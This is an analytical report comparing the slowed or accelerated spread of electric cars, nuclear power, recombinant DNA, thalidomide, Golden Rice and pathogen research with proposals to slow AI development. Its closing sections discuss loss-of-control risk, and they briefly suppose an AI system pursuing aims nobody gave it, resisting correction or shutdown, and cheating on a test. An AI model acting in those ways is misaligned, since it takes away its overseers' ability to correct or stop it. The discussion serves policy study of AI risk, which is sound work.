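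EU law requires new cars to emit no CO₂ from the exhaust from 2035, effectively banning new petrol and diesel cars. A European Commission proposal would lower the requirement to a 90 per cent cut and let carmakers offset the rest with low-carbon steel and fuels. The IEA projects that electric cars would still account for more than 90 per cent of European car sales in 2035 if the proposal became law. The forecast may be wrong, but it suggests that Europe is adjusting the speed of the switch to electric cars without abandoning it.

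### What the American reversal did

The United States reversed its policy on electric cars within a year. In January 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to end their support for electric vehicles. In July Congress abolished the fines for missing fuel-economy standards and ended the tax credit for electric cars after 30 September. The IEA records that the Environmental Protection Agency later repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles.

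Buyers hurried to claim the credit before it ended. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which lobbies for carmakers in the United States, reports that electric cars took a record 12.6 per cent of sales in the third quarter of 2025, 3.1 percentage points more than in the second. Electric car sales in the last quarter were 45 per cent lower than a year earlier.

Some of that collapse was a change in timing, since people who bought in September did not need a car in October. Battery electric cars made up 6 per cent of American sales in the third quarter of 2026, down from 10 per cent a year before, according to government data in EconoTimes' *U.S. New Light-Duty Vehicle Sales Tilt Toward Conventional Hybrids* (2026). Plug-in hybrids brought the total to about 7 per cent. The fairest comparison is with the second quarter of 2025, before most of the rush, when the Alliance's figures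 imply a share of 9.5 per cent. That is a loss of roughly a quarter, which is serious but much smaller than the headlines suggested. It probably understates the effect of the policy, because oil became more expensive in the meantime and should have pushed buyers towards electric cars.

Sales may now be recovering. Slashdot's *America's Demand for EVs Increases, as Dealerships Run Low on EV Models* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Americans bought 83,300 electric cars and trucks in October 2026, 11 per cent more than in October 2025. But October 2025 was the first month without the credit, so the comparison is with a weak month.

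Carmakers suffered more than the market did. *The electric car slows down, GM closes battery factories* (Williams, 2026) reports that General Motors (GM) delivered about 25,500 electric cars in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, down from 66,501 in the rush a year earlier. GM took a $6 billion charge for cutting electric car and battery production, according to *Schlechtes E-Auto-Geschäft*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus. *西方发起第二轮纯电竞争* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts Ford's charges at about $19.5 billion and those of the world's main carmakers at $55 billion by early 2026.

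Washington caused only part of that $55 billion, which includes charges at Volkswagen and Stellantis. Huxiu explains that the companies had assumed fast growth in demand, buyers willing to pay extra, stable policy and quickly falling costs, which did not all hold at once. The charges, which are not losses on cars sold, mostly reflect cancelled projects, payments to suppliers and factories now worth less than they cost to build. Ford dropped its large electric pickup, the F-150 Lightning, but kept investing in a smaller one called the Fathom, which it plans to deliver from autumn 2027 at a base price of $28,350.

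Workers were hurt too. *How Trump's war on EVs derailed America's auto-factory revival* (Hall, Eckert and Kirkham, 2026) reports from Lordstown, Ohio, where GM and the Korean company LG Energy Solution had built a $2.3 billion battery plant. A few weeks after the credit ended, the joint venture announced that work would stop in January 2026. It laid off about 480 people indefinitely and told the other 850 that it would not need them for many months.

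The reversal's effect abroad is harder to measure, because American carmakers were already behind. Chinese companies supplied 60 per cent of the world's electric cars in 2025, and North American companies about 15 per cent. In the Middle East, Tesla had about half of electric car sales when they began to grow in 2020, but only around 15 per cent by 2025. BYD, a Chinese company that entered that market in 2022, had 60 per cent by 2025. The end of the tax credit in September 2025 cannot have caused these changes, but the reversal did reduce production at home just as American firms needed practice. The IEA finds that most battery plants take more than five years to get close to their planned output, so a company that stops a plant after four years has already paid for it but misses much of the learning.

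### What tariffs on Chinese cars did

Electric cars cost around 35 per cent less to make in China than in advanced economies, the IEA estimates. The United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent in 2024, which has kept Chinese brands almost entirely out of the market. The EU added duties of up to about 35 per cent to its usual 10 per cent in the same year. The EU duties slowed Chinese companies down, but EU imports of electric cars still rose by around 35 per cent in 2025, to more than 900,000, and almost 60 per cent of them came from China.

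Drivers pay for the protection. In 2025 battery electric sport utility vehicles (SUVs) cost about the same as conventional ones in China, around 10 per cent more in Germany and a little under 25 per cent more in the United States. Larger batteries account for some of the American gap, but batteries also cost more per kilowatt-hour outside China. In 2026 the average pack cost $88 per kilowatt-hour in China, $130 in Europe and $145 in North America, where tariffs and a shift to local production raised the price by 16 per cent in one year, as Kothari reports.

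Openness to imports helped electric cars spread in Mexico. In 2025, Chinese electric cars sold there for 10 per cent less than the average conventional car, and electric sales tripled. Mexico then imposed a 50 per cent tariff from January 2026, which may undo much of this progress.

Some countries have used trade policy to attract factories instead of just keeping cars out. Thailand waived import duties for foreign carmakers that promised to build cars there. BYD moved production of the Dolphin, Thailand's best-selling battery electric car, from China to a Thai factory, and the car's list price fell from 700,000 to about 640,000 baht. Thailand got cheaper cars and a factory, though a Chinese company owns the factory. A large country with its own carmakers might find that deal less attractive.

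### Does resistance only postpone the change?

Critics of the American reversal argue that it will delay electric cars at home and let foreign competitors take over the industry. Sales of conventional cars peaked worldwide in 2017, according to the IEA, and existing policies would bring the electric share to about half by 2035. China and other emerging economies will account for 60 per cent of demand for cars over the next decade, and Chinese companies are already strong there. The critics conclude that a country that protects its carmakers from electric competition will have to make the same change later, with higher costs and less experience.

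Several events of 2026 fit this account. In November Ford began making battery cells in Michigan with technology from the Chinese company CATL, the world's largest battery maker, as International Business Times' *Ford Starts Making EV Battery Cells in Michigan With China's CATL Technology* (2026) reports. Ford helped to invent the mass market for cars, and it now relies on a Chinese company for the most expensive part of an electric car. Plummer (2026), in *Trump Shuns E.V.s and Wind Power, but He's Pouring Billions Into Batteries*, describes how federal officials who oppose electric cars are spending heavily on American battery production, because data centres and military drones need batteries too. The $7,500 credit had helped to build the same industry by creating customers for it.

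The evidence that resistance merely postpones the change is more mixed. Germany's electric share was 31 per cent in 2022. The country ended its purchase subsidies in 2023, and the share was back to around 30 per cent in 2025, a loss of about three years. But the recovery came with tighter EU limits and tax breaks for company cars. Sales have been slower to return where nothing replaced the lost support. In New Zealand they fell by 70 per cent in 2024, after the government removed a discount, and then stabilised. Canada's share fell from nearly 17 to 11 per cent in 2025, partly because a national rebate ended. The change may well be inevitable in the long run, but these countries show how much policy affects its timing.

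A country that loses the industry can still get the technology. Nepal has almost no carmakers, yet its electric share has risen faster than almost any other country's since 2020 because it imports cheap cars from China. Countries that waited could buy after Chinese taxpayers and earlier buyers had paid for the production that brought costs down. This is an excellent bargain for a country without a car industry. The United States is in a worse position because its tariffs keep its drivers from getting the low prices that came with waiting.

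China's early lead in electric cars has not made everyone rich, either, because competition within the country has squeezed profits. A country that sets out to lead an industry may succeed and still find that the industry loses money for years. Car sales in China fell by more than 20 per cent in the first half of 2026, and the IEA counts over 1 million electric cars exported in the previous eighteen months that had not yet been registered abroad.

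Opponents of the switch also have objections that do not depend on who wins.

Many people do not want an electric car at current prices. In a 2025 survey of 3,000 EU citizens, the median price respondents were willing to pay was around €20,000, while fewer than one in ten battery electric models cost less than €30,000. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also points out that the United States added only one public charging port for every 30 new electric cars. Nearly 96 per cent of owners would consider another electric car, according to ABC News' *Electric vehicle sales are plummeting. Will they soon become too niche?* (2026), but owners were already interested enough to buy one. These concerns are a good reason to improve charging and let in cheaper models, but a weaker defence of the present American market, where the government has excluded the cheapest cars.

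Electric vehicles could use more than 1,500 terawatt-hours a year by 2035, about six times as much as in 2025. The IEA calculates that this would add only about 4 per cent to the world's electricity demand, though more than 10 per cent in Europe. Fast chargers could still overload local networks, though charging at off-peak times would help. Preparing the grid will take money and planning, but the grid doesn't limit how many cars can be electric.

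**Minerals.** The price of lithium more than doubled between the start of 2025 and the start of 2026, and the price of cobalt doubled after the Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted exports. Manufacturers have partly adapted by using lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt and now make up more than half of the market for vehicle batteries. Dependence on China is harder to reduce. China makes over 80 per cent of the world's battery cells, and in October 2025 it announced export controls on battery materials and machinery, then suspended them for a year. Still, a country cut off from batteries could keep driving the electric cars it has, even though it could not build new ones, whereas losing its oil supply would stop cars already on the road.

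Electric cars have fewer moving parts, so people who make engines and gearboxes have reason to worry about their jobs. Lordstown shows that abandoning the switch halfway also destroys jobs. Workers would be better off with almost any steady policy than with one that encourages companies to build plants and then takes away their customers.

Subsidies cost taxpayers money, and companies can come to depend on them. LG Energy Solution reported operating earnings of more than $400 million in 2024, but would have lost about $650 million without American production credits. Denmark, Norway and Türkiye accounted for more than 75 per cent of European government support for electric cars in 2025, but less than 15 per cent of electric car sales in Europe's fifteen largest markets. Subsidies make most sense while costs are still falling steeply, and Norway's decision to end its tax relief by 2028 is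 easier to defend than keeping it permanently.

Hybrids that cannot plug in are a more serious challenge because they offer a different direction, not just a slower pace. They burn less petrol than ordinary cars, need no charger and use a much smaller battery than electric cars. In Japan they made up around a third of sales in 2025, while electric cars had less than 3 per cent. In the United States hybrids' share rose to 16 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Japanese carmakers avoided some of the worst losses on electric cars because hybrids brought in profits and let them choose when to invest. But their sales fell in China, the world's largest car market, and International Business Times' *Toyota, Nissan and Honda Suffer Steep China Sales Declines* (2026) attributes this to their slow move to electric cars. Hybrids have served Japanese firms well where buyers still want petrol, but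 have done little to protect their sales where buyers have moved on. If battery prices start falling again, more markets will probably become like China's.

The record therefore suggests that a country wanting to make electric cars does badly if it starts, stops and starts again, because it pays for the factories and then misses out on the production experience. It doesn't show that resistance is always a mistake, since a country that only wants to drive electric cars can wait.

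### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Some of this carries over to AI. AI companies also learn by building and selling, and revenue from one model helps pay for the next. A country that stopped developing AI for years while others continued might have to license it from a rival, as Ford does with batteries. Companies in both industries plan many years ahead, so a rule they can foresee will cost them less than a sudden change of direction.

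The comparison is a much weaker argument for welcoming AI at full speed. An electric car replaces a familiar product and does the same job. Regulators know what a car is for, how it can hurt people and how to test it, and the EU can write its limits in grams of CO₂ per kilometre. Nobody has a comparable unit for the dangers of a frontier AI model, and many of its abilities become apparent only after training.

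Mistakes about electric cars can also be reversed. The American government ended its credit for buyers, but a later government can restore it. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, although EconoTimes' *U.S. EV Makers Plan Without Assuming Buyer Credits Return* (2026) finds that three American manufacturers are not counting on the credit's return. The harm to the people of Lordstown is real but economic, and money and new work can repair at least part of it. If a government misjudged an AI system that could cause mass death or escape human control, there might be no later government able to correct the error.

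Electric cars also differ from AI in where the harm comes from. Petrol cars pollute the air and warm the climate, so every year of delay prolongs a known harm, and a faster switch is usually safer. The harms that worry critics of AI would come from the new technology itself, which is a reason to go slower. An accelerationist can fairly reply that AI would also relieve existing harms, such as disease, so delaying it does harm too. But electric cars pose no catastrophic risk to weigh against the pollution they prevent. With AI, one has to weigh the harm of delay against the risks of the technology, and the success of electric cars does not show which is greater.

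Learning curves are also less reassuring for AI. Cheaper batteries are good for nearly everyone, but cheaper AI gives more people access to dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. New battery factories take years to reach full output, and batteries can't help design them. AI models already help build their successors, so the time between versions may shrink just when regulators need more of it.

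Governments used a good deal of coercion to guide the switch to electric cars. They taxed petrol cars, fined carmakers that missed their targets, and in the EU set a date after which companies could no longer sell petrol cars. This is much closer to guiding a technology than to leaving it alone, and it involved resisting one profitable technology to promote another. Governments could do this because a substitute was available, which may not be true of the most capable AI. But anyone who offers electric cars as the model for AI policy is recommending binding standards with deadlines, which some products would fail to meet.

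## What happened when technologies were slowed on purpose?

Cases where people feared a new technology and held it back are better precedents for slowing AI than electric cars, which governments promoted because the old technology was doing the harm. Five such cases have left enough evidence to examine. Restraint seems to have been worthwhile for recombinant DNA and for the sedative thalidomide. Closing nuclear power stations probably caused more deaths than it prevented. The delay to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent blindness, may have done so too, though the size of the loss is disputed. Nobody can say what the United States gained or lost by pausing experiments on dangerous viruses.

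### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another, often *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, but dropped the plan after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. No law backed the request, but scientists seem to have complied. Many of the signatories were asking for a halt to their own work, unlike most of those who signed the 2023 open letter on AI.

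The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could restart, with precautions that matched the likely danger, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The precautions included sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued similar rules for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed them in stages from 1979 as the research continued without any sign of harm.

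The delay did some harm. In 1978 a Harvard group had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England because American rules required the tightest containment for it. A rival team working with the start-up Genentech built the gene from chemicals instead, and human insulin made by bacteria reached American patients in 1982. Until then, people with diabetes used insulin from pigs and cattle, so probably few of them died for lack of human insulin.

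It is harder to say what the rules prevented. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, and none followed when the rules loosened, which suggests that most of the experiments were never very dangerous. But the scientists could not have known this in 1974. They stopped briefly, at a time when they gave up little by stopping, and wrote rules that others could relax as evidence came in. The restraint also had a large gap, because in the same years the Soviet Union was building up a secret biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering. The moratorium worked among scientists who published their results and needed each other's good opinion.

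### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957, and doctors in many countries later recommended it for morning sickness. In September 1960 an American company asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell it. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling its drug if the agency didn't object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer, found the evidence of safety too weak and sent the application back each time the company submitted it. She was worried at first about nerve damage in adults, and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

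In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Grünenthal, its German maker, withdrew the drug that month, and the American company gave up its application for FDA approval in March 1962. By the usual estimate, thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, several thousand of them in West Germany. The FDA counted 17 affected babies in the United States, whose mothers had taken trial samples or got the drug abroad. East Germany also refused to approve it and had few cases.

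This case leaves the least doubt of the five, because the outcomes in countries that sold the drug show what would have happened if the others had sold it too. A year of ordinary sales in the United States would plausibly have harmed thousands of children. Patients lost little without the drug, since doctors had other sedatives.

Kelsey did not foresee the birth defects when the application first arrived, but her delay gave others time to discover them in children from countries that had already approved the drug. A country that waits can learn from its neighbours' mistakes, but only if the harm does not spread across borders. If every country had waited, doctors would have needed better animal tests to find the same danger.

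The scandal also led the United States to require, from 1962, that companies prove any drug worked, as well as that it was safe, before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the stricter law had kept so many useful drugs off the market that it did patients more harm than good. We cannot tell from the benefits of refusing thalidomide whether the permanent rules that followed helped patients overall.

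### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors almost at once and closed the last in April 2023. Japan took its reactors out of service one after another, and by May 2012 none was running.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates how much each power plant would have generated if the closed reactors had kept running. It uses a machine-learning model trained on hourly data from 2010 to 2017, including demand, weather, fuel prices and plant output. Germany lost about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants replaced more than half of it, and gas, imports and lignite (a soft, dirty coal) replaced most of the rest.

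The economists estimated the extra deaths by multiplying each plant's extra output by its emission rates for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles, then applying published estimates of how these pollutants affect health. They arrived at about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

| Effect of the closures | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage, at $50 a tonne of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
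| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Net cost | About 12.2 |

The largest item depends on valuing each life at $7.9 million. At $3 million, one of the lowest figures the economists had seen for Germany, the total falls by about half. They also tried a second method, comparing readings from pollution monitors near each plant with the plant's output. It gave mortality costs of $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. The economists call the two results remarkably consistent, but they differ by a factor of two, which is a large gap for an estimate of deaths. Part of the difference is because the second method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant.

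*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, a revised paper published in 2022, estimates the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, well below the widely quoted $12 billion. Deaths from air pollution still make up most of that cost.

Could the risk of an accident justify the closures? Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely an accident would have to be. They assumed that the policy would cost about $12 billion a year for 21 years and that a disaster like Fukushima would cost $750 billion, the highest estimate they found. The closures would then break even if the probability of one such disaster in Germany over that period were

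$250 billion / $750 billion ≈ 33 per cent.

They cite an estimate that the world's reactors have an even chance of producing an accident on this scale every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of those reactors, so if they were as safe as the average, the risk of such an accident there over 21 years would be no more than about 1 per cent. At the bottom of the revised cost range, the break-even probability drops to roughly 10 per cent, which is still ten times that risk. A government could defend the closures only if it thought German reactors were far more dangerous than average, or cared much more about one large disaster than about the same number of deaths spread over many years.

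Critics have disputed the comparison. *Nuclear and Coal Phaseout*, a paper on the website of Austria's climate ministry, denies that Germany burned more fossil fuel after deciding to close its reactors. The totals support this, because new renewable power more than replaced the lost nuclear power, as Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* explains. But if the reactors had kept running, the same wind and solar power would have replaced coal. Jarvis and colleagues also allowed for the possibility that the closures encouraged Germany to build more renewables, which lowered their estimate from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

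Mark Delucchi, a research scientist at Berkeley, told Grist that everybody already knew coal was worse than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. That is a fair point about building new reactors. But Germany was closing existing reactors, and could have closed coal plants first.

Other estimates of the German death toll vary widely. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimate 5,800 deaths. The campaign group WePlanet, in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), gives 24,000. The two estimates cover different periods and use different assumptions about health, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

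In Japan the main evidence concerns heating. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that electricity became more expensive after the shutdowns and people used less of it. According to Jarvis and colleagues' summary, this caused substantial increases in deaths during very cold weather. Neidell and colleagues estimated that more people died this way than from the accident, not counting any deaths from dirtier air. The benefit to weigh against these deaths is the chance of preventing another accident, since closing reactors could not undo the one that had already happened. That chance was probably higher in Japan than in Germany because of the earthquakes. A temporary closure for inspections was also easier to defend than keeping sound reactors idle for years.

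Slowing a technology can cause harm that nobody expects at the time. Deschenes (2022) points out in *Out of phase* that when Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany was still getting 55 per cent of its natural gas from Russia and was about to close its last three nuclear reactors.

### Golden Rice

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 researchers produced a prototype of Golden Rice, with two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene too, which turns it yellow. According to figures in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014), lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The developers intended to provide the technology free of charge. By 2014 no country had approved the rice for farmers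 to grow. It faced strict rules for genetically modified crops and campaigns by Greenpeace and others.

Wesseler and Zilberman estimate that India lost about 1.4 million disability-adjusted life-years in a decade because of the delay, a figure that includes years of blindness and illness as well as years lost to early death. If the whole loss came from the deaths of children who would otherwise have lived another 60 years, about 23,000 children would have died. That number would be higher if the calculation gave less weight to distant years, as such calculations often do.

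In the paper's model, a government knows the health benefits of the rice but fears some additional cost that may not be real. It can approve the rice now or wait for news that will show whether the cost is real. The news arrives at a random date, with a constant chance *h* per year, so the average wait is 1/*h* years. With probability *q*, the fear proves groundless. Waiting protects the government from an irreversible mistake, but children go without the vitamin in the meantime.

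Wesseler and Zilberman then reason that, since India had not approved the rice, its government must have acted as though approval carried an additional cost of at least $199 million a year. That figure measures the fear needed to explain the delay, not whether the rice would do any damage. It is also valid only if India had a finished product to approve.

Critics dispute that. Glenn Davis Stone of Washington University in St Louis and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher, argued in 2016 that breeders were still struggling to make Golden Rice yield as much as ordinary rice, according to the university's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. Poor farmers have little reason to plant a lower-yielding crop.

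Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had slowed the breeding as well as the approval. Each insertion of new genes into a plant counts as a separate "event" and needs its own expensive approval, so breeders had to pick one event and cross it into local varieties over many generations instead of putting the genes into many varieties at once. Wesseler and Zilberman had counted the delay from 2002 because experienced breeders had expected the rice to be ready by then.

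The reply is good, but it does not justify the start date of 2002. Forms of Golden Rice contain from 1.6 to 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and the earliest were at the bottom of that range. On the developers' own timetable, optimised varieties were ready only in 2010. Wesseler and Zilberman also assume that farmers would adopt the seed slowly at first and then faster, so most of the benefit in their decade comes near its end. Counting from 2010 would therefore remove most of the loss they found. Regulators caused part of the eight-year delay and ordinary plant breeding caused part, but nobody has convincingly separated the two. The figure of 1.4 million is best read as what India would have gained if Golden Rice had been ready in 2002, as its breeders hoped.

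Golden Rice might not have reached the children who needed it even if it had been approved sooner. Stone argued in 2020 that it also needed a company to grow enough seed and a way to get the grain to poor families (WashU, *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, 2020). The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Vitamin supplements and fortified food can do the same job, so delay does less harm where people can get them. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that those methods had been available for years and that vitamin A deficiency persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

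### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two research teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in the wild. Other scientists feared that an altered virus could escape and start the pandemic the research was supposed to help prevent. In 2012 flu researchers voluntarily suspended the work for about a year.

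In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax, bird flu and forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air among mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. NIH allowed some projects to resume, including work on MERS, and lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for such proposals.

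Nobody can point to a vaccine that the pause delayed or an outbreak that it prevented. This would be expected even if the pause did a great deal of good. Suppose the paused experiments had carried a one in 1,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. Stopping them for three years would have saved 30,000 lives on average. But there would have been a 99.7 per cent chance that the experiments would not have started a pandemic in that time even if they had continued, so the pause would probably not have prevented one.

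The pause was also limited to a short list of viruses and to American federal money, so foreign governments and private funders could carry on. It gave officials time to write a procedure but did not settle the argument. After Covid-19 appeared, scientists and politicians fought over whether American-funded work on coronaviruses in Wuhan should have counted as restricted research. In May 2025 an executive order again stopped federal funding for dangerous experiments of this type and called for stricter rules.

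### When restraint has held

| Case | Who had to hold back | Substitutes | Could outsiders see the activity? | Could the feared harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Molecular biologists, many with public grants | Older methods; animal insulin | Yes if scientists published, no if they worked in secret | Not if a dangerous organism spread |
| Thalidomide | One applicant and its distributors | Other sedatives | Yes | Not for the children affected, but withdrawal stopped new cases |
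| German nuclear power | Four large companies under one government | Coal, gas, imports, renewables | Yes | Only partly, and over decades |
| Golden Rice | Breeders and seed suppliers in each country | Supplements and fortified food, where they reached people | Yes | Largely, by ending cultivation, though genes can spread to other rice |
| Pathogen experiments | Specialised laboratories in several countries | Safer experiments, for some questions | Poorly, since it resembles ordinary virology | Not once a pandemic began |

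Restraint was easiest to maintain when one institution controlled approval or funding that everyone needed. The FDA could keep thalidomide out of American pharmacies, and NIH could require the researchers it funded to follow safety rules. Neither agency could restrain people who did not need its approval or money, such as Soviet weapons scientists.

Substitutes made restraint easier to accept, but not always wise. Germans could close reactors without losing electricity, so they hardly noticed that the coal burned instead was killing people. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned fossil fuel plants, which earned more after the reactors closed. Jarvis and colleagues think these earnings softened the companies' opposition to a policy that cost their nuclear business $1.6 billion a year in operating profits. The Tokugawa shoguns had similarly paid gunsmiths even when they made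 no guns.

In the cases that turned out well, the restraint could also be lifted once the evidence came in. Kelsey asked for particular evidence, and the Asilomar scientists tied each level of precaution to a type of experiment. Germany, by contrast, set a closing date for its reactors that did not depend on the results of further safety tests.

Delaying a technology and releasing it can both cause irreversible harm. A child who goes blind for lack of vitamin A does not recover when a regulator finally approves golden rice. But a government can prevent further losses by lifting the restriction, whereas a released virus keeps spreading whatever the government decides. This is a reason to accept more delay to prevent a pandemic than to avoid a sleeping pill's known and treatable side effects.

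### The victims nobody can name

When a regulator approves a harmful drug, newspapers are likely to publish photographs of the victims. Deaths from delaying a good drug are harder to notice, because the patients die of the disease they already had and their families never learn that a treatment existed. Deschenes makes the same point about Germany, where people remember their fear after Chernobyl but cannot trace a death to a particular coal plant. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported closing the reactors.

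Successful restraint is hard to see. Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember arms races and failed treaties but pay little attention to weapons that nobody built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and engineers abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft. Historians may then conclude that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when governments gave it up because they feared the risks or because of a treaty.

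People undercount both the victims of delay and the disasters that delay averts. Researchers can correct the undercount of victims when they have good data. Jarvis and colleagues could estimate deaths from coal because they had hourly records and well-established research on air pollution. But no records exist of accidents that did not happen, so published estimates of the harm caution does will tend to be more precise than estimates of the harm it prevents. The gap is widest for rare catastrophes.

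### Does any of this apply to a technology that confers power?

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that slowing a valuable technology would not be a radical step. She lists technologies whose progress or use seems much slower than it could be because of worries about safety or ethics, including genetically modified food, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. According to Grace, the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that people "make real choices about technology" and that the economic forces they act against are weaker than most suppose.

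The list shows that people don't always build whatever is profitable. It also suggests that restraint can do harm, since some of the examples may have led to many deaths.

A determinist can reply that few of these technologies offered a decisive advantage. A country that bans fracking pays more for gas, but its neighbours do not gain the power to conquer it. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, made this point when they warned against drawing lessons about large sacrifices from small ones. It also applies to the five cases here, where thalidomide, for example, would have given the United States no advantage over other countries. Grace's closest examples to a decisive technology are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and Grace adds that maybe these "just aren't useful".

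The weaker of Grace's two answers is that even valuable discoveries often lie unused. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is good evidence that incentives can be slow to work. But we can learn little from it about restraint under competition, because nobody was holding penicillin back while a rival raced to develop it.

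The better answer is that dangerous AI might not be an advantage at all. Grace argues that if a system would probably destroy whoever built it, it is worth no more to its owner than a useless machine, so there is no economic pressure to resist. A government would only need to understand the danger to hold back. That is roughly what happened in 1974, when the scientists who wanted to do the experiments also feared them. The argument fails if the danger is uncertain, or if developers expect large profits before it arrives, because a company may then reasonably think it can collect the gains and stop in time.

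Maas thinks the record of restraint is better than people expected, but is cautious about AI. Countries and companies have found it easier to give up technologies that needed long development with nothing to sell along the way, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. Maas judged all three conditions absent or weaker for AI. The builders of a nuclear-powered aircraft had nothing to sell until it flew, but an AI company can sell each model and spend the money on the next.

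## Which dangers is a slower pace meant to reduce?

People who want AI to advance more slowly mainly fear loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for biological or cyber attacks, and the seizure of power by a small group. They hope a slower pace would leave time to find faults, build defences and pass laws before the most dangerous models are built, though it would not rule out any of these dangers. Whether that would work depends on how people use the time, and how urgent it is depends on how fast AI is improving.

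### How extra time could lower the risk

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three things that determine whether people can develop advanced AI safely. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but he writes here only for himself.

- *Safety progress* is the ability to develop each new level of capability safely.
- *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.
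- *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

A slower pace gives safety research and risk evaluation more time, and even a fairly small change in pace can determine whether safety work keeps up. Suppose a company needs eight months to find and fix the faults in each generation of its models. If a new generation arrives every six months, the company falls two months further behind each time. If one arrives every ten months, the company has two months to spare.

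Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 shows why evaluation needs time. The company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, for example, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement largely on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including the results of its own tests. If the model had been dangerous, that evidence would have come too late to prevent its release.

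Carlsmith wants governments and companies to start "building the brakes" now so that they can slow down if the evidence gets worse. Without that ability, knowing about a danger would be little use to them. Someone who thinks current models are safe could also support building the brakes now.

Extra time can also achieve nothing. Companies may spend it on products, or keep improving their algorithms while a rule limits only their computing power. Carlsmith points out that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than computing power, and that better algorithms let developers do more with any computing power that escapes the rule. This may create an overhang, a stock of unused know-how or computing power that allows a sudden jump when the slowdown ends.

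The extra time from a slower pace is also wasted if safety researchers cannot learn what they need from current models, for example because a fault appears only in stronger ones. Stronger models may also be better research assistants, so slowing their development could slow safety work. Carlsmith answers that even if AI does most of the safety research, it matters how long it has to do it. This suggests slowing down once models can help a great deal but before they are dangerous, though nobody knows where that point is, or whether it exists.

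### How each danger depends on speed

People lose control of an AI system if it pursues aims that nobody gave it and they cannot correct it or switch it off. Developers can learn to prevent this from the failures of weaker systems, such as a model that cheats clumsily on a test, because these reveal a fault while it does little harm. The value of that warning depends on how soon a model with the same fault could do serious damage. Researchers have a good chance of finding the cause if they have five years, but if they have six months, the company may already be training the more dangerous model. A company that moves faster by leaving more of the research to AI may also have fewer staff who understand how its newest model was developed.

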